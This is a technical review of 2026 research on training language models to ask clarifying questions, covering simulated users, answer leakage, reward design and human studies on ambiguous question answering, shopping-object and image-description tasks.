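AmbigQA's labels are an unreliable standard because its annotations have gaps, which also led Tang and colleagues to build a cleaner set of 100 questions. Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits the idea that ambiguity depends on the model. They built half of GPT-4's examples from answers that AmbigQA's annotators listed, and half from different answers that Llama 2 gave to the same question. After preference training, Llama 2 scored 25.9 when it had learned to ask from the annotators' half, 28.3 from its own half, and 32.8 from both.

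### Why asking helped when there was only one answer

Always asking a clarifying question improved F1 about as much on single-answer questions as on ambiguous ones, even though clarification should not help when a request has only one reading. For two of the three models, the improvement was larger on single-answer questions.

| Model | Gain on single-answer questions | Gain on ambiguous questions |
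|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Gemma | 14.6 | 11.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general, as well as distinguish between readings of a question. But the simulated user has access to the expected answer, so another possible explanation is that its replies reveal part of that answer.

In the evaluation GPT-4 plays the users, with instructions not to include the expected answer in a reply. Zhang and colleagues also apply a filter. If the expected answer appears in the reply, they discard the reply and count the attempt as a failure. This catches verbatim leaks but lets hints through, and their own examples of single-answer questions contain some:

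- A user asks when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out, and the model asks whether they mean the one released in 2013 or the one released in 2022. The user replies "The one released in 2013." The model then answers 7 August 2013, which is correct. Without the exchange it had answered 26 March 2010.
- A user asks who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, and the model asks which individual or organization won it. The user replies "The individuals who won", in the plural, and the model names both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. Without the exchange it had named only Satyarthi.
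- A user asks how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The reply mentions "islands and islets", and the model's answer changes from 600 to the expected "607 islands and islet".

Someone who wanted to know when the film came out might not know the year. The Nobel exchange is even stranger, because the model asks the user their own question. Baan and colleagues tell their models that a clarifying question is effective only if the user can answer it without knowing the answer to the original question. A simulator that has the answer in its prompt can't enforce that condition.

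The claim that hints explain the gain is an inference, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often hints occur. Two of their other examples suggest a different explanation. In one, a user asks when an episode of a *Guardians of the Galaxy* game was released and, when the model asks which platform, replies that they mean all of them. The reply contains no hint about the date, but the model's answer still changes from a wrong date to the right one. Perhaps the extra text helped it recall the date. Some single-answer questions may also have a second reading that the annotators missed, in which case asking about it was sensible.

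The training may have made hints more valuable. The preference data came from Natural Questions, where only about 10% of the training questions have more than one distinct answer. Each of the rest has just one simulated user, and one clarifying question can outrank another only if its reply leads the model to that user's answer, so these comparisons reward whatever draws out a useful reply. Zhang and colleagues did use a different simulator in training, partly so that the models would not overfit to one simulator. But that simulator also sees the expected answer, so a model could learn to seek hints from one and succeed with the other.

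An experiment could separate the explanations by rerunning the single-answer questions with a simulated user who knows only what the question means. That user would have nothing to add, so any remaining gain would have to come from something other than leaked answers.

### Limiting what the simulated user can reveal

Giving the simulator the answer is practical because it requires only a question and a set of answers, which is all that most question-answering datasets contain. If annotators have also written out the readings, as they did for AmbigQA, the simulator can work from those. Berant and colleagues give their simulator the unambiguous version of the question and have it reply only from that. If the user means the first Harry Potter book, the simulator can answer when the model asks "book or movie?", but it has to say that it doesn't know when the model asks whether they mean the hardcover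 or the paperback.

Baan and colleagues do the same for ambiguous questions, but for clear ones they give their simulator the reference answer. They found that answer in 1.7% of the simulator's replies, or 0.7% when they left out cases where the model's own question already contained it. Such leaks accompanied only 1.9% of the wrong answers that clarification corrected. Verbatim leaks therefore seem rare, but this kind of count would miss an indirect leak such as "The one released in 2013."

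Strict simulators create the opposite problem. In one of Baan and colleagues' conversations, a user who wants to know the breed of the dog in *Midsomer Murders* asks what the dog is called. The model asks which of the show's two detectives they have in mind, and the simulator answers "I don't know", because the detective has nothing to do with the breed. A real user would probably have said that they meant the breed. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) restricts the simulated user further. Its simulator has one prepared clarifying question and a prepared reply, which it returns if the model's question means the same thing. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant", even if the model's question is sensible.

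A simulated user who gives information too readily can spoil training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions during customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order. They rewarded each question by how much the reply raised the probability that the model gave to the user's true goal. In early runs, the simulated user answered vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next part of the goal, and the model soon asked little else. The researchers then trained the model with a user who answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the model asks for something specific. They kept the cooperative user for testing, so the final scores do not depend on the strict user's habits.

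Instructions don't fully control a simulator either. Pranav M R and colleagues told theirs to give one detail at a time and to deflect open-ended questions. They audited 667 of its replies to one of their trained models and found that 31% contained two or more hidden details. The model had asked specifically for only 18% of the details it received. Nearly all the others concerned a topic the model had raised, so the simulator rarely gave unrelated details, but broad questions still drew out more than its instructions allowed.

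## One hidden target: ambiguous object references and redacted image descriptions

Two training systems from late 2026 give each episode one correct target and a simulated user who knows it. The target is an object in a shop in one system and the full description of a picture in the other. Both systems produced models that ask far better questions than untrained models. But both penalize every difference from the target, including differences a real user might not care about, so they also reward questions about those differences.

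### Asking until one candidate is left

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) builds its episodes from SIMMC 2.1, a dataset of conversations between shoppers and an assistant. A shopper says something like "How highly rated is that one?", and the dataset lists every object they could mean. The model sees the conversation and each candidate's brand, price, customer rating, sizes and position, but not its colour, pattern or type. At each turn it either asks about one of eleven attributes or ends the episode by naming an object. A scripted user answers every question with the target's true value for that attribute.

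The model scores +1 for choosing the right object and −1 for choosing a wrong one. It loses 0.1 for each question and may ask at most three. With two equally likely candidates left, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them leads to a score of 0.9. Guessing would be better only if the penalty for a question exceeded 1, ten times its actual size.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy wrote an oracle to find out how many questions each episode needs. The oracle is a program that is given the target and queries the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates, repeating this until only the target is left. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need three or more, or have no solution because some candidates match on every attribute.

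They compared four ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches the model to copy the oracle's decisions. The other three methods start from the result.
- *GRPO*, a common reinforcement-learning method, plays each episode four times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, so a redundant question in a successful attempt gets as much as a useful one.
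- *ArCHer* adds a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward each possible turn will lead to.
- *BACE*, their own method, freezes the SFT model and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. Reinforcement learning trains only a small chooser that picks one of the two, partly on the basis of how many candidates remain.

The table shows the results, averaged over five runs for the reinforcement-learning methods. The last two columns show how often a model asked exactly as many questions as the oracle.

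| Method | Reward, all episodes | Reward, ambiguous episodes | Right number of questions, two needed | Right number of questions, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.486 | −0.427 | 5% | 6% |
| SFT | 0.938 | 0.803 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 0.765 | 70% | 35% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 0.740 | 65% | 34% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 0.810 | 85% | 83% |

The untrained model asked a question in 52% of the clear episodes and 26% of the ambiguous ones. Most of these were not clarifying questions. In a smaller development set, 368 of its opening replies counted as questions. It offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart, in 234 of them and asked which object the shopper meant in only 6. A model instructed never to ask scored higher than the untrained model, at 0.584.

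After SFT, the model asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one. This is easier than it sounds because a clear episode lists only one candidate, so the model can tell from the length of the list whether to ask. 150 training episodes were nearly enough to learn this. Knowing when to stop asking is harder, and GRPO and ArCHer made the model worse at it. After training with either method, it usually stopped one question too early. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model mostly stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes.

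BACE's lead over SFT is tiny. A difference of 0.002 over the whole test set amounts to about five points of reward, or two or three right answers in place of wrong ones. BACE's advantage is that its chooser learned from the outcomes of episodes, whereas SFT needs the oracle's decision at every step. (BACE still depends on an SFT model to write the questions.)

In every run, over 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking until only one candidate remained. A good learner should find this rule, given the payoffs. Whether it is a good rule for a shop assistant depends on whether the remaining candidates differ in a way that matters to the shopper.

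### When the remaining candidates give the same answer

In one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's examples, a shopper asks "How highly rated is that one?" with seven tops in view. The oracle first asks which sizes are available, and the reply, "M", leaves two tops. Both have the same brand, price and rating, so "2.9" is the right answer whichever top the shopper meant.

But the model has to name an object. If it guesses now, it scores −0.1 on average, counting the question it has already asked. If it first asks where the top is, it scores 0.8. The scoring rule therefore rewards a second question that can't change what the shopper hears. That question's value of information is 1 if the score depends on the object's number and 0 if it depends on the rating. At this stage the request doesn't have two readings in the sense used so far, because both candidates lead to the same answer.

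Another example shows how this affects the comparison between methods. A shopper asks for the sizes of a grey jacket and of a red and white one, but the episode has only one target, so it covers only half of the request. There are eight candidates, and a question about the brand leaves five, all the same jacket in sizes XS and L. The SFT and BACE models then ask which side of the scene the jacket is on and whether it is at the top or bottom, and they score 0.7 for naming the right one. The GRPO and ArCHer models skip the last question, name the wrong copy of the jacket and score −1.2. All four models could have correctly told the shopper the sizes after the question about brand.

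On episodes that need several questions, GRPO and ArCHer most often err by stopping one question short. Some of these errors are harmless, as here, but others are serious, for instance if the shopper asked what the jacket costs and the two remaining jackets have different prices. None of the paper's metrics separates the two kinds, so the ranking of the methods shows how well each one identifies objects, and only indirectly how well it would serve shoppers. For requests for information, a builder could avoid the problem by scoring the rating or the sizes instead of the object's number.

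The targets are also partly arbitrary. In 48% of the ambiguous training episodes, a later turn identifies one object. In another 29%, a later turn narrows the choice to two objects, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy use the first as the target. In the remaining 23%, no later turn narrows the choice, so they pick a candidate at random. A shopper who goes on to talk about two jackets may well have meant both. Such an episode has several valid readings, but the scorer accepts only one.

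Like the simulators that had the expected answer in their prompt, the scripted user can tell the model things a real shopper wouldn't know, even the rating the shopper has just asked for. It can't mention colour, which a real shopper would probably mention first. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that they have not tested their models with users who are vague or wrong, as real users can be.

### Rebuilding a redacted description

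A shop has a limited number of objects, but a request for a picture can leave out almost anything. Pranav M R and colleagues create the missing information themselves, by starting from a complete description and removing parts of it:

1. They take photographs with long descriptions written by people. The descriptions in this dataset, *DOCCI* (2024), average 136 words, against 11 in COCO, an older collection of image captions.
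2. A language model splits each description into single facts. It gives each fact an importance weight between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?" Only descriptions with at least 20 facts stay in, which leaves 479 of 2,000.
3. A program draws a number *k* between 1 and 15 and hides *k* of the facts. Facts with higher weights are more likely to be hidden. A language model then turns the remaining facts into a short request.
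4. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks questions. The simulated user answers them from the full description, and says it has no preference if the description doesn't settle the matter.
5. The assistant writes a complete description of the picture, and another model applies the checks for the hidden facts to it.

The score is the share of the hidden detail that the final description recovers:

*u* = Σ *wᵢ* *χᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

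where the sums run over the hidden facts, *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i*, and *χᵢ* is 1 if the description passes its check and 0 if not. For training, Pranav M R and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the reward is simply the number of recovered facts divided by *k*. The importance weights affect only which facts get hidden, and they return later in a check on the results.

One of the paper's test requests describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight facts. The facts and weights below come from the paper, and the last column shows an invented outcome.

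| Hidden fact | Weight | In the final description? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | yes |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | yes |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 | yes |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 | yes |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 | no |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | yes |
| The birds sit apart | 0.6 | no |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | yes |

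Suppose the model asks what is on the sign and learns about the horse and buggy. Further questions reveal their direction, the outline, the weathering and the tree. The model infers the blue sky from the request, which specifies daytime. Its last questions are about things the description doesn't mention. It has recovered six of the eight facts, for a reward of 6/8 = 0.75. Weighted by importance, the score would be 4.1/5.4 = 0.76.

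Training compares 32 attempts at the same request. If they average 0.60, this attempt counts as +0.15, and training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including the wasted questions. An attempt that recovered only four facts would count as −0.10. Asking questions doesn't lower the score, and neither does guessing wrong, because a description that puts the birds side by side fails the same check as one that doesn't mention their spacing.

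### Better questions, but no better sense of when to stop

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one model with a patient simulated user, who answers all *k* questions, and another with an impatient one, who may stop early and answers about two thirds of them on average. They then tested both models and the untrained model on 78 new pictures.

| Share of hidden facts recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
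|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| *k* questions, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

With *k* questions and a patient user, training raised recovery by 50.6 and 48.7 percentage points. When the models could not ask questions, one did slightly but not significantly worse than the untrained one, and the other gained only 3.4 points. Training therefore mainly taught the models to get information from the user and hardly improved their guesses. Some of the gain came from the broad questions mentioned earlier, which drew out several facts at once.

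In another test, the model chose when to stop, up to a limit of 2*k* questions. Pictures averaged about 8.6 hidden facts, so the limit averaged around 17. With a patient user, the patient-trained model asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden facts, and the impatient-trained model asked 4.8 fewer. Across both kinds of simulated user, the trained models' recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than with a fixed number of questions.

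In training, a program or the simulated user always set the number of questions, so the models never practised deciding when to stop. The reward also gives them no reason to stop early, since another question can only help. Their under-asking therefore doesn't show that they judged the remaining facts not worth asking about. It partly offsets the bias towards needless questions, but only by accident, because it doesn't depend on whether the missing facts matter.

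### Does the user care about the birds?

A description of a photograph records what is in it, such as two birds sitting apart. After redaction, the simulated user acts as if it had wanted the birds apart from the start. The simulated user said it had no preference in 15% of its replies to the patient-trained model, but its instructions reserve that reply for matters the description leaves open. A person who wants a picture of a caution sign might well have no preference about the birds, the tree or the direction of the light pole, yet each of these facts adds 1/8 to the reward, as much as the horse and buggy.

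Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object to simulated users of this kind in general. They argue that if the user can answer anything, an assistant does best by bombarding them with questions at the start. They cite GPT-5.2, which asked a median of nine questions in their shopping benchmark.

Saracay and colleagues also surveyed 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature before giving a preference. Participants could also answer "I don't care", but the researchers grouped that answer with definite preferences, so their results don't show how often a question is about something the user doesn't care about.

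Pranav M R and colleagues' study has three features that could limit the bias: the importance weights, the limits on questions, and a test with real people.

The importance weights help a little when the program chooses which facts to hide, because they make a prominent fact more likely to go missing than a trivial one. Rescoring the results with them is a weaker check than it seems, because the weights are often too similar to change the scores much. Pranav M R and colleagues rescored all 15 of their test conditions this way and got the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.985 between the two scores. But in the caution-sign episode, the weights run only from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model that recovers any six of the eight facts gets a weighted score between 0.70 and 0.80. The weights are also a language model's estimates of how much the picture would change without each fact, which is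 different from how much the user would mind.

Weighted scores averaged 0.7 percentage points higher than unweighted ones, so the models recovered important facts only slightly more often than minor ones.

A model allowed *k* questions for *k* facts can ask about every fact if it wastes no questions, so the limit doesn't force it to set priorities. The impatient user makes questions scarcer, and Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training with this user might teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first. They found no sign of this. When an impatient user answered up to *k* questions in testing, the model trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9% of the facts, and the model trained with the patient user recovered 69.1%. A likely reason is that every fact earned the same reward, so when questions were scarce, training favoured questions that brought in many facts, whether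 or not the facts were important.

The object game's penalty of 0.1 per question is too small to matter next to the 2-point difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### The test with real people

The human study gives a better but still partial answer. Pranav M R and colleagues registered their plan in advance and analysed 456 sessions by 76 people. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant. The participant could stop at any time, and the system then generated a single picture. Each person did three sessions with the untrained model and three with the patient-trained one.

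| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Duration in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity between picture and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both gains are small, perhaps because the first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. But the trained model's gain was nearly twice the other model's, after fewer questions and in less time. Its advantage was clearest in sessions with three to five answers. With no answers or one, the models did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the improvement came from the questions.

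The study can't show whether people would care about the birds in a picture of their own. The participants had a photograph to copy and expected a bonus for a close match, so every visible detail counted, just as it did for the simulated user. No one asked them whether they liked the result. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't necessarily mean people are more satisfied, and that people are often still forming their tastes or would rather leave some details to the assistant.

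Two findings nevertheless suggest that the bias does less harm with real people than the reward alone would imply. First, people stopped early. They answered a median of three questions out of a possible 15, even with the photograph in front of them and money at stake, so the model rarely got as far as asking about the birds. This protection depends on the user having a button that ends the questions, and on the model asking about the important things first, which the reward does little to encourage.

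The other is the kind of question the trained model asked. The untrained model often asked yes-or-no questions about a single point, such as whether the sun was directly above the main boat. The trained model more often asked what the background or the scene should include. A broad question lets users leave out details they don't care about, such as the birds, but it takes more effort to answer. After adjusting for differences between the pictures and in the number of questions, the trained model's questions were 21 words longer on average and people's answers were 17 words longer. The extra effort may be another reason participants stopped sooner.

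Both rewards also leave out what happens after the questions end. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions made participants more satisfied but less careful, so they accepted more faulty answers unchanged.

A more direct remedy is to weight each missing detail by how much it matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this for programming tasks, with a reward that depends partly on how much each type of missing information affects success and partly on whether a user could answer the question. The paper reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way enabled as many successful fixes as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

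Picture requests have no such test of success, so a builder would have to ask people which details they care about, let the simulated user say "I don't mind", and subtract a penalty from the reward for each question. Suppose the person who wants the caution sign cares only about the four hidden facts that describe the sign. Each fact would then be worth 1/4. With a penalty of 0.05, a question about the birds would lower the reward by that amount, whereas under the present rule a successful question about them raises it by 0.125.

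## One hidden intent with a bonus for asking on ambiguous questions

Training made the shop assistant and the picture model ask from the start, so neither shows whether hiding the intent is enough to make a model that never asks start asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tests this. Its training system, CIGAsk, hides one intent and gives the model a bonus for asking when annotators have labelled the question ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng then trained the same model without the bonus.

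### Financial questions with a detail removed

The main experiments use *PACIFIC*, a dataset of questions about financial documents. Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022) built it from clear questions about company reports, which experts had already answered. An annotator arranged the questions into conversations and made some ambiguous by deleting one detail, such as a year or a region. A second annotator wrote a clarifying question about the missing detail, and the deleted words became the user's reply. Each ambiguous question therefore has one intent and one reference answer.

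In one example, a table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The user means the end of 2019, so the reference answer is 73,260. The model may ask up to three questions before answering. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the intent and instructed to reveal no data values, to give only the detail the model asks for, and to push back on vague questions. A model without the training asked for more context, got the same question back and answered 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

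### The three parts of the reward

- The *answer score* is the word-overlap F1 between the final answer and the reference.
- The *information gain* measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the reference answer with the reply and without it. The reward is 0.3 × ln(*P* with reply / *P* without reply), with the logarithm limited to the range from −0.5 to 2.
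- The *ambiguity bonus* depends on the annotators' label and on whether the model asked at least one question:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4 without the reply and 0.9 with it. The information gain then adds 0.3 × ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.24 to the score. With a correct answer and the bonus, the episode scores 1.54. A model that picks one of the two years at random gets 0.5 on average for its answer and loses 0.3 for not asking, so its average score is 0.2.

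In the terms of the Georgia example, the bonus acts as a turn cost that depends on the label. On a clear question, asking costs 0.3. On an ambiguous one the cost is −0.6, because asking turns a penalty of 0.3 into a bonus of 0.3. The model never sees the label, so it has to predict it. If *g* is the probability that annotators called the question ambiguous, asking changes the expected bonus by

0.6*g* − 0.3(1 − *g*) = 0.9*g* − 0.3,

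which is positive when *g* is above one third. The bonus therefore favours asking even about some questions that are probably clear. (The training method, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which blurs this threshold.)

Only 16% of the PACIFIC questions are labelled ambiguous, so a model that always asked would lose bonus. Li and colleagues also train on AmbigQA data, where 79% of the examples are ambiguous and always asking would gain an average of 0.41 per question.

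### What happens without the bonus

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions.

| Parts of the reward | F1 | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information gain | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer score alone | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row is a plain hidden-intent episode with no penalty for asking. The answer score alone should favour asking, since the model can't tell which year the user means and a question would settle it. But the trained model asked on fewer than one in eleven ambiguous questions, so hiding the intent was not enough to teach it to ask.

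A likely reason is that the model had stopped asking clarifying questions before reinforcement learning began. When a prompt let it choose, it had originally asked on 32.9% of ambiguous questions and 41.0% of clear ones, but after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,300 example conversations, it asked none in testing. During reinforcement learning, the model makes five attempts at each question, so if 1% of attempts include a clarifying question, only about 5% of the groups of five attempts contain one for the reward to reinforce.

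Even then, the answer score can reinforce asking only when the question leads to a better answer. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the model's questions failed. Often the model answered its own question without waiting for the user, or merely restated the request.

The bonus removes this obstacle. When the model asks a clarifying question in only some of its attempts at an ambiguous question, those attempts gain 0.6 relative to the rest, whether or not the answer improves. But the bonus can't get the model to start asking, because if it doesn't ask in any of the five attempts, they all lose the same 0.3 and their relative rewards don't change.

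The information gain has less effect on the ask rate because training compares questions only with other questions in the same group. If the five attempts contain only one question in total, its gain equals the group average and has no effect. The information gain therefore mainly teaches the model which questions are better.

Other hidden-intent systems have the same difficulty. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, trained models on tasks in which users had unstated goals. Early in training, every attempt had the same outcome in between 31% and 81% of the groups of attempts, depending on the model and task, so a method based on outcomes had nothing to learn from those groups. Models trained with one such method had steadily shorter conversations on two of the three benchmarks, and they often acted before they had enough information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a related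 gap on AmbigQA, where models recognize that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask about it.

Models can sometimes keep asking when trained with a hidden intent. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's models did, but they had learned to ask before reinforcement learning began, whereas the CIGAsk model had to learn during it.

### How much of the result depends on one run

Li and colleagues ran each version only once, but the large effect on asking looks solid because it also appeared with two other bonus sizes. The model asked on 68.1% of ambiguous questions with a bonus of 0.1 and on 78.9% with a bonus of 0.5, compared with 17.1% without a bonus.

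The effect on answer quality is less certain. F1 was 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1 and 70.3 with a bonus of 0.5, both below the 73.6 with no bonus. There is no obvious reason why a bonus of 0.3 would raise F1 by six points while smaller and larger bonuses lower it. Chance variation between runs may be about as large as the F1 differences in the table.

Even with the bonus, the ask rate on ambiguous questions fell to 23.3% and F1 to 60.7 when Li and colleagues used the model being trained, instead of the frozen one, to compute the information gain. They suggest that the information gain score shifts as the model that computes it changes.

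A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, trained with the bonus but not the information gain, learned to ask about as often as the version with both. However, its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero. The bonus is the same for a useless clarifying question as for a good one, and on an ambiguous question it can outweigh a loss of up to 0.6 in the answer score.

### Which answers count as correct

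Li and colleagues compare the final answer with a set of accepted answers and keep the highest F1, but they never define the set. If it included the answers to all readings, the scoring would accept any valid reading, and the model would have almost no reason to ask except the bonus.

The PACIFIC ablation almost certainly tests a hidden intent, because the annotators made each ambiguous question from one clear question with one expert answer. A figure for the wrong year is therefore a wrong answer.

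AmbigQA is less clear, because Li and colleagues describe its questions as having multiple targets. The dataset sizes suggest but don't prove that they made a separate episode for each reading. Min and colleagues have 10,036 training questions, 47% of them with more than one answer, while Li and colleagues list 19,244 training examples. If each episode has its own reading, its targets may only be different ways of writing one answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and asking is still worthwhile.

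### The price of the label

The ambiguity label means that annotators saw more than one reading or, in PACIFIC, deleted part of the question. It doesn't indicate whether asking the user would help. One PACIFIC conversation shows the difference. The original question was about write-offs of lease and loan receivables in December 2019, and the annotator shortened it to "What were the write-offs in December 2019?" The assistant asks which portfolio segment the user means, the user replies that they want both, and the answer is 16 million for leases and 47 million for loans.

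A model that gave both figures immediately would have told this user what they wanted to know. CIGAsk's reward would give it 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but would give a model that asked first at least 1.3 unless the reply lowered the frozen model's estimate. The bonus therefore trains the model to ask a question even though the reply doesn't change the answer.

A covering answer does even worse when the user wants only one figure. If the model gives the carryforward for both years as two bare numbers, it gets an F1 of 0.67 and loses 0.3, for a total of 0.37, even though a reader could take in both figures at a glance. Stating an assumption cannot help, because the model's instructions tell it to give only the value, without explanation, and the episode ends after it answers.

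The stricter definition of ambiguity used by Lee and colleagues gives an idea of how often AmbigQA's labels don't match whether a clarifying question would be useful. About a third of the questions labeled ambiguous in their sample (206 of roughly 605) don't meet that definition. On those questions, a bonus tied to the old labels would reward asking when one combined answer would do, such as a list of locations for "Where was Pirates of the Caribbean 2 filmed?" Lee and colleagues also found 15 questions labeled clear that had a reading the annotators missed, and on these the bonus would penalize a sensible question.

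The full system also asked for clarification needlessly, on 26.0% of clear PACIFIC questions. Because clear questions are much more common than ambiguous ones, they account for about three in five of the conversations in which it asked anything. This mistake may be easy to make on PACIFIC because many of its clear questions also leave words out. For example, "How about that for EMEA?" is clear only to someone who has followed the conversation.

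The recipe doesn't always produce this many. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, the ask rate was 81.3% on ambiguous questions and only 3.1% on clear ones. (Its F1 of 77.4 was also above the 72.6 that Berant and colleagues report for their cost-conditioned system with the same starting model, on a differently balanced test.)

Training without any clear requests may be riskier. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a model on requests with details removed and a penalty of 2.0 for answering too early. On a separate benchmark, the model asked about 94% of vague tasks, up from 65%, but directly answered only 63% of clear ones, down from 100%. The test was tiny, though, as the reported fractions fit 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones.

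A builder can also do without labels. In the customer-service system of Deng and colleagues (2026), the reward is the information gain alone. Not asking scores 0 and is compared directly with the questions, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than not asking. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2, while the success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. But this model started out asking too much. A model that never asks would score 0 on every attempt and so have nothing to learn from.

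### Unfamiliar questions and unreliable users

Li and colleagues also tested the PACIFIC-trained model on 500 questions from each of two general-knowledge datasets it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't ask too often.

For TriviaQA that seems fair, since quiz questions usually have one intended answer. But ambiguity is common in NQ Open, the collection of Google searches behind AmbigQA. If half of the 500 questions were ambiguous, the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in five of those, even if it never asked about a clear one. The low rate may mean that what the model learned from financial tables only partly carries over to other questions. Some of its clarifying questions were sensible, such as asking which year a user meant by "who won oscar for best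 director this month".

All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones, which may already ask more readily. Training also relied on a simulated user who cooperates and knows exactly what they want. Using a 7-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o as the simulator changed little. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the ask rate on ambiguous questions fell to 46.2% and F1 to 67.7. Li and colleagues checked eight of this smaller simulator's replies by hand and found that only one matched the intent in its prompt. For example, when the model asked which expense the user meant, the simulator answered research and development instead of administrative costs. Real users make such mistakes less often, but they can be vague or undecided, and Li and colleagues have not tested the system with them.

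## Rewarding a response that covers every reading

The trained systems described in the last three sections all need a user, usually a simulated one, to answer the model's questions. A model that covers every reading in one response doesn't need a reply. CIGAsk's reward discouraged such responses, giving only 0.37 to one that contained two bare figures, one of them right. IntentRL, Saparina and Lapata's training method, encourages them.

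The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first reasons in writing about what a request could mean, then lists up to five readings, each followed by an answer. It should give just one reading when the request is clear. The training data needs only the correct answers to each request, so nobody has to write the readings or any clarifying questions.

### Recall for ambiguous requests, precision for clear ones

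To score a response, a program compares each of the model's answers with each reference answer and gives every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For text, it is word-overlap F1. The program then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Because each reference can be matched with only one answer, repeating an answer in other words earns no extra credit.

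Call the total similarity *S*, the number of reference answers *n* and the number of answers the model gave *m*. The reward is

- *S*/*n* (recall) if the request has several reference answers, and
- *S*/*m* (precision) if it has only one.

One example from the paper uses a passage about the history of Silesia, a region in Central Europe. The user has just learned when Bohemia ruled Silesia and asks, "What other state ruled it?" The trained model gave five answers. The table scores them assuming the reference answers are the three in the paper's shortened version of the example.

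| Model's answer | Matching reference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Greater Moravia | Greater Moravia | 1 |
| early Polish state | The early Polish state | 1 |
| Piast duchy | none | 0 |
| Holy Roman Empire | The Holy Roman Empire | 1 |
| Austrian Habsburg Monarchy | none | 0 |

The total is 3, so the reward is 3/3 = 1, and the two unmatched answers do not lower it. A model that gave only "early Polish state" would get 1/3. If annotators had considered the question clear, with "early Polish state" as its only answer, the five-item list would get 1/5 and the single answer would get 1.

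The passage supports both unmatched answers. Silesia became a Piast duchy in the 12th century and passed to the Habsburgs in 1526. Reference lists can be incomplete, as AmbigQA's are, and this is one argument for using recall.

The model isn't told which reward applies, so it has to judge whether a request is ambiguous. Suppose it finds two possible readings and can answer both. If it answers both, it scores 1 when the request is ambiguous and 0.5 when it is clear. If it answers only the more likely one, it scores 0.5 when the request is ambiguous and, provided it picked correctly, 1 when it is clear. Answering both is therefore better whenever the request is more likely than not to be ambiguous.

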